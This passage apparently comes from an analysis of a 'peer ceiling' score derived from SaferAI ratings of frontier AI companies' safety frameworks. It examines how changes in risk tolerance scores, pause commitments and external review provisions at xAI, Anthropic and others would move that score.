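The ceiling probably did fall on risk tolerance. In July 2025, xAI scored 75% and 50% on the two criteria for expressing tolerance in numbers, according to the Future of Life Institute sheet. It now scores 0% on both, and the best scores of any company are 10% and 0%. Restoring xAI's earlier scores would add about 2.7 points to the ceiling. But the changes that Stelling and colleagues list for xAI don't include its risk tolerance, so stricter scoring may explain the drop as much as weaker text does.

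The ceiling is much less sensitive to the loss of pause commitments, which makes it a poor way to detect a general retreat. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI share the top score of 50% on the criterion about halting development, so Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitment would not change the ceiling. xAI's score is odd, since it says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause commitments. Even if all four leaders fell to 0%, the ceiling would drop by only 0.8 points, because five other companies would still have 25%. Leaving out Anthropic's entire framework would lower it by just 2.9 points.

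The ceiling could even rise, although Anthropic has given up its best-known commitment. Anthropic's new policy has a section on external review of its risk reports, which covers how to choose reviewers and what access they get. The best score for third-party verification of misuse safeguards is currently 25%. If SaferAI gave the new policy 75% on this criterion, that score would replace the ordinary one of 40% and add about 1.5 points to the ceiling.

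The published scores are already out of date for Anthropic, which ranks first and had reached version 3.4 of its policy by 8 July 2026. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which SaferAI left out because the older policy was more comprehensive. The Future of Life Institute reports that all of the frontier five have published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approach, so other scores may be out of date too. The institute describes SaferAI's ratings as last updated in July 2026, but that update doesn't seem to have produced a new peer ceiling, and the 54% figure still rests on Anthropic's version 2.2.
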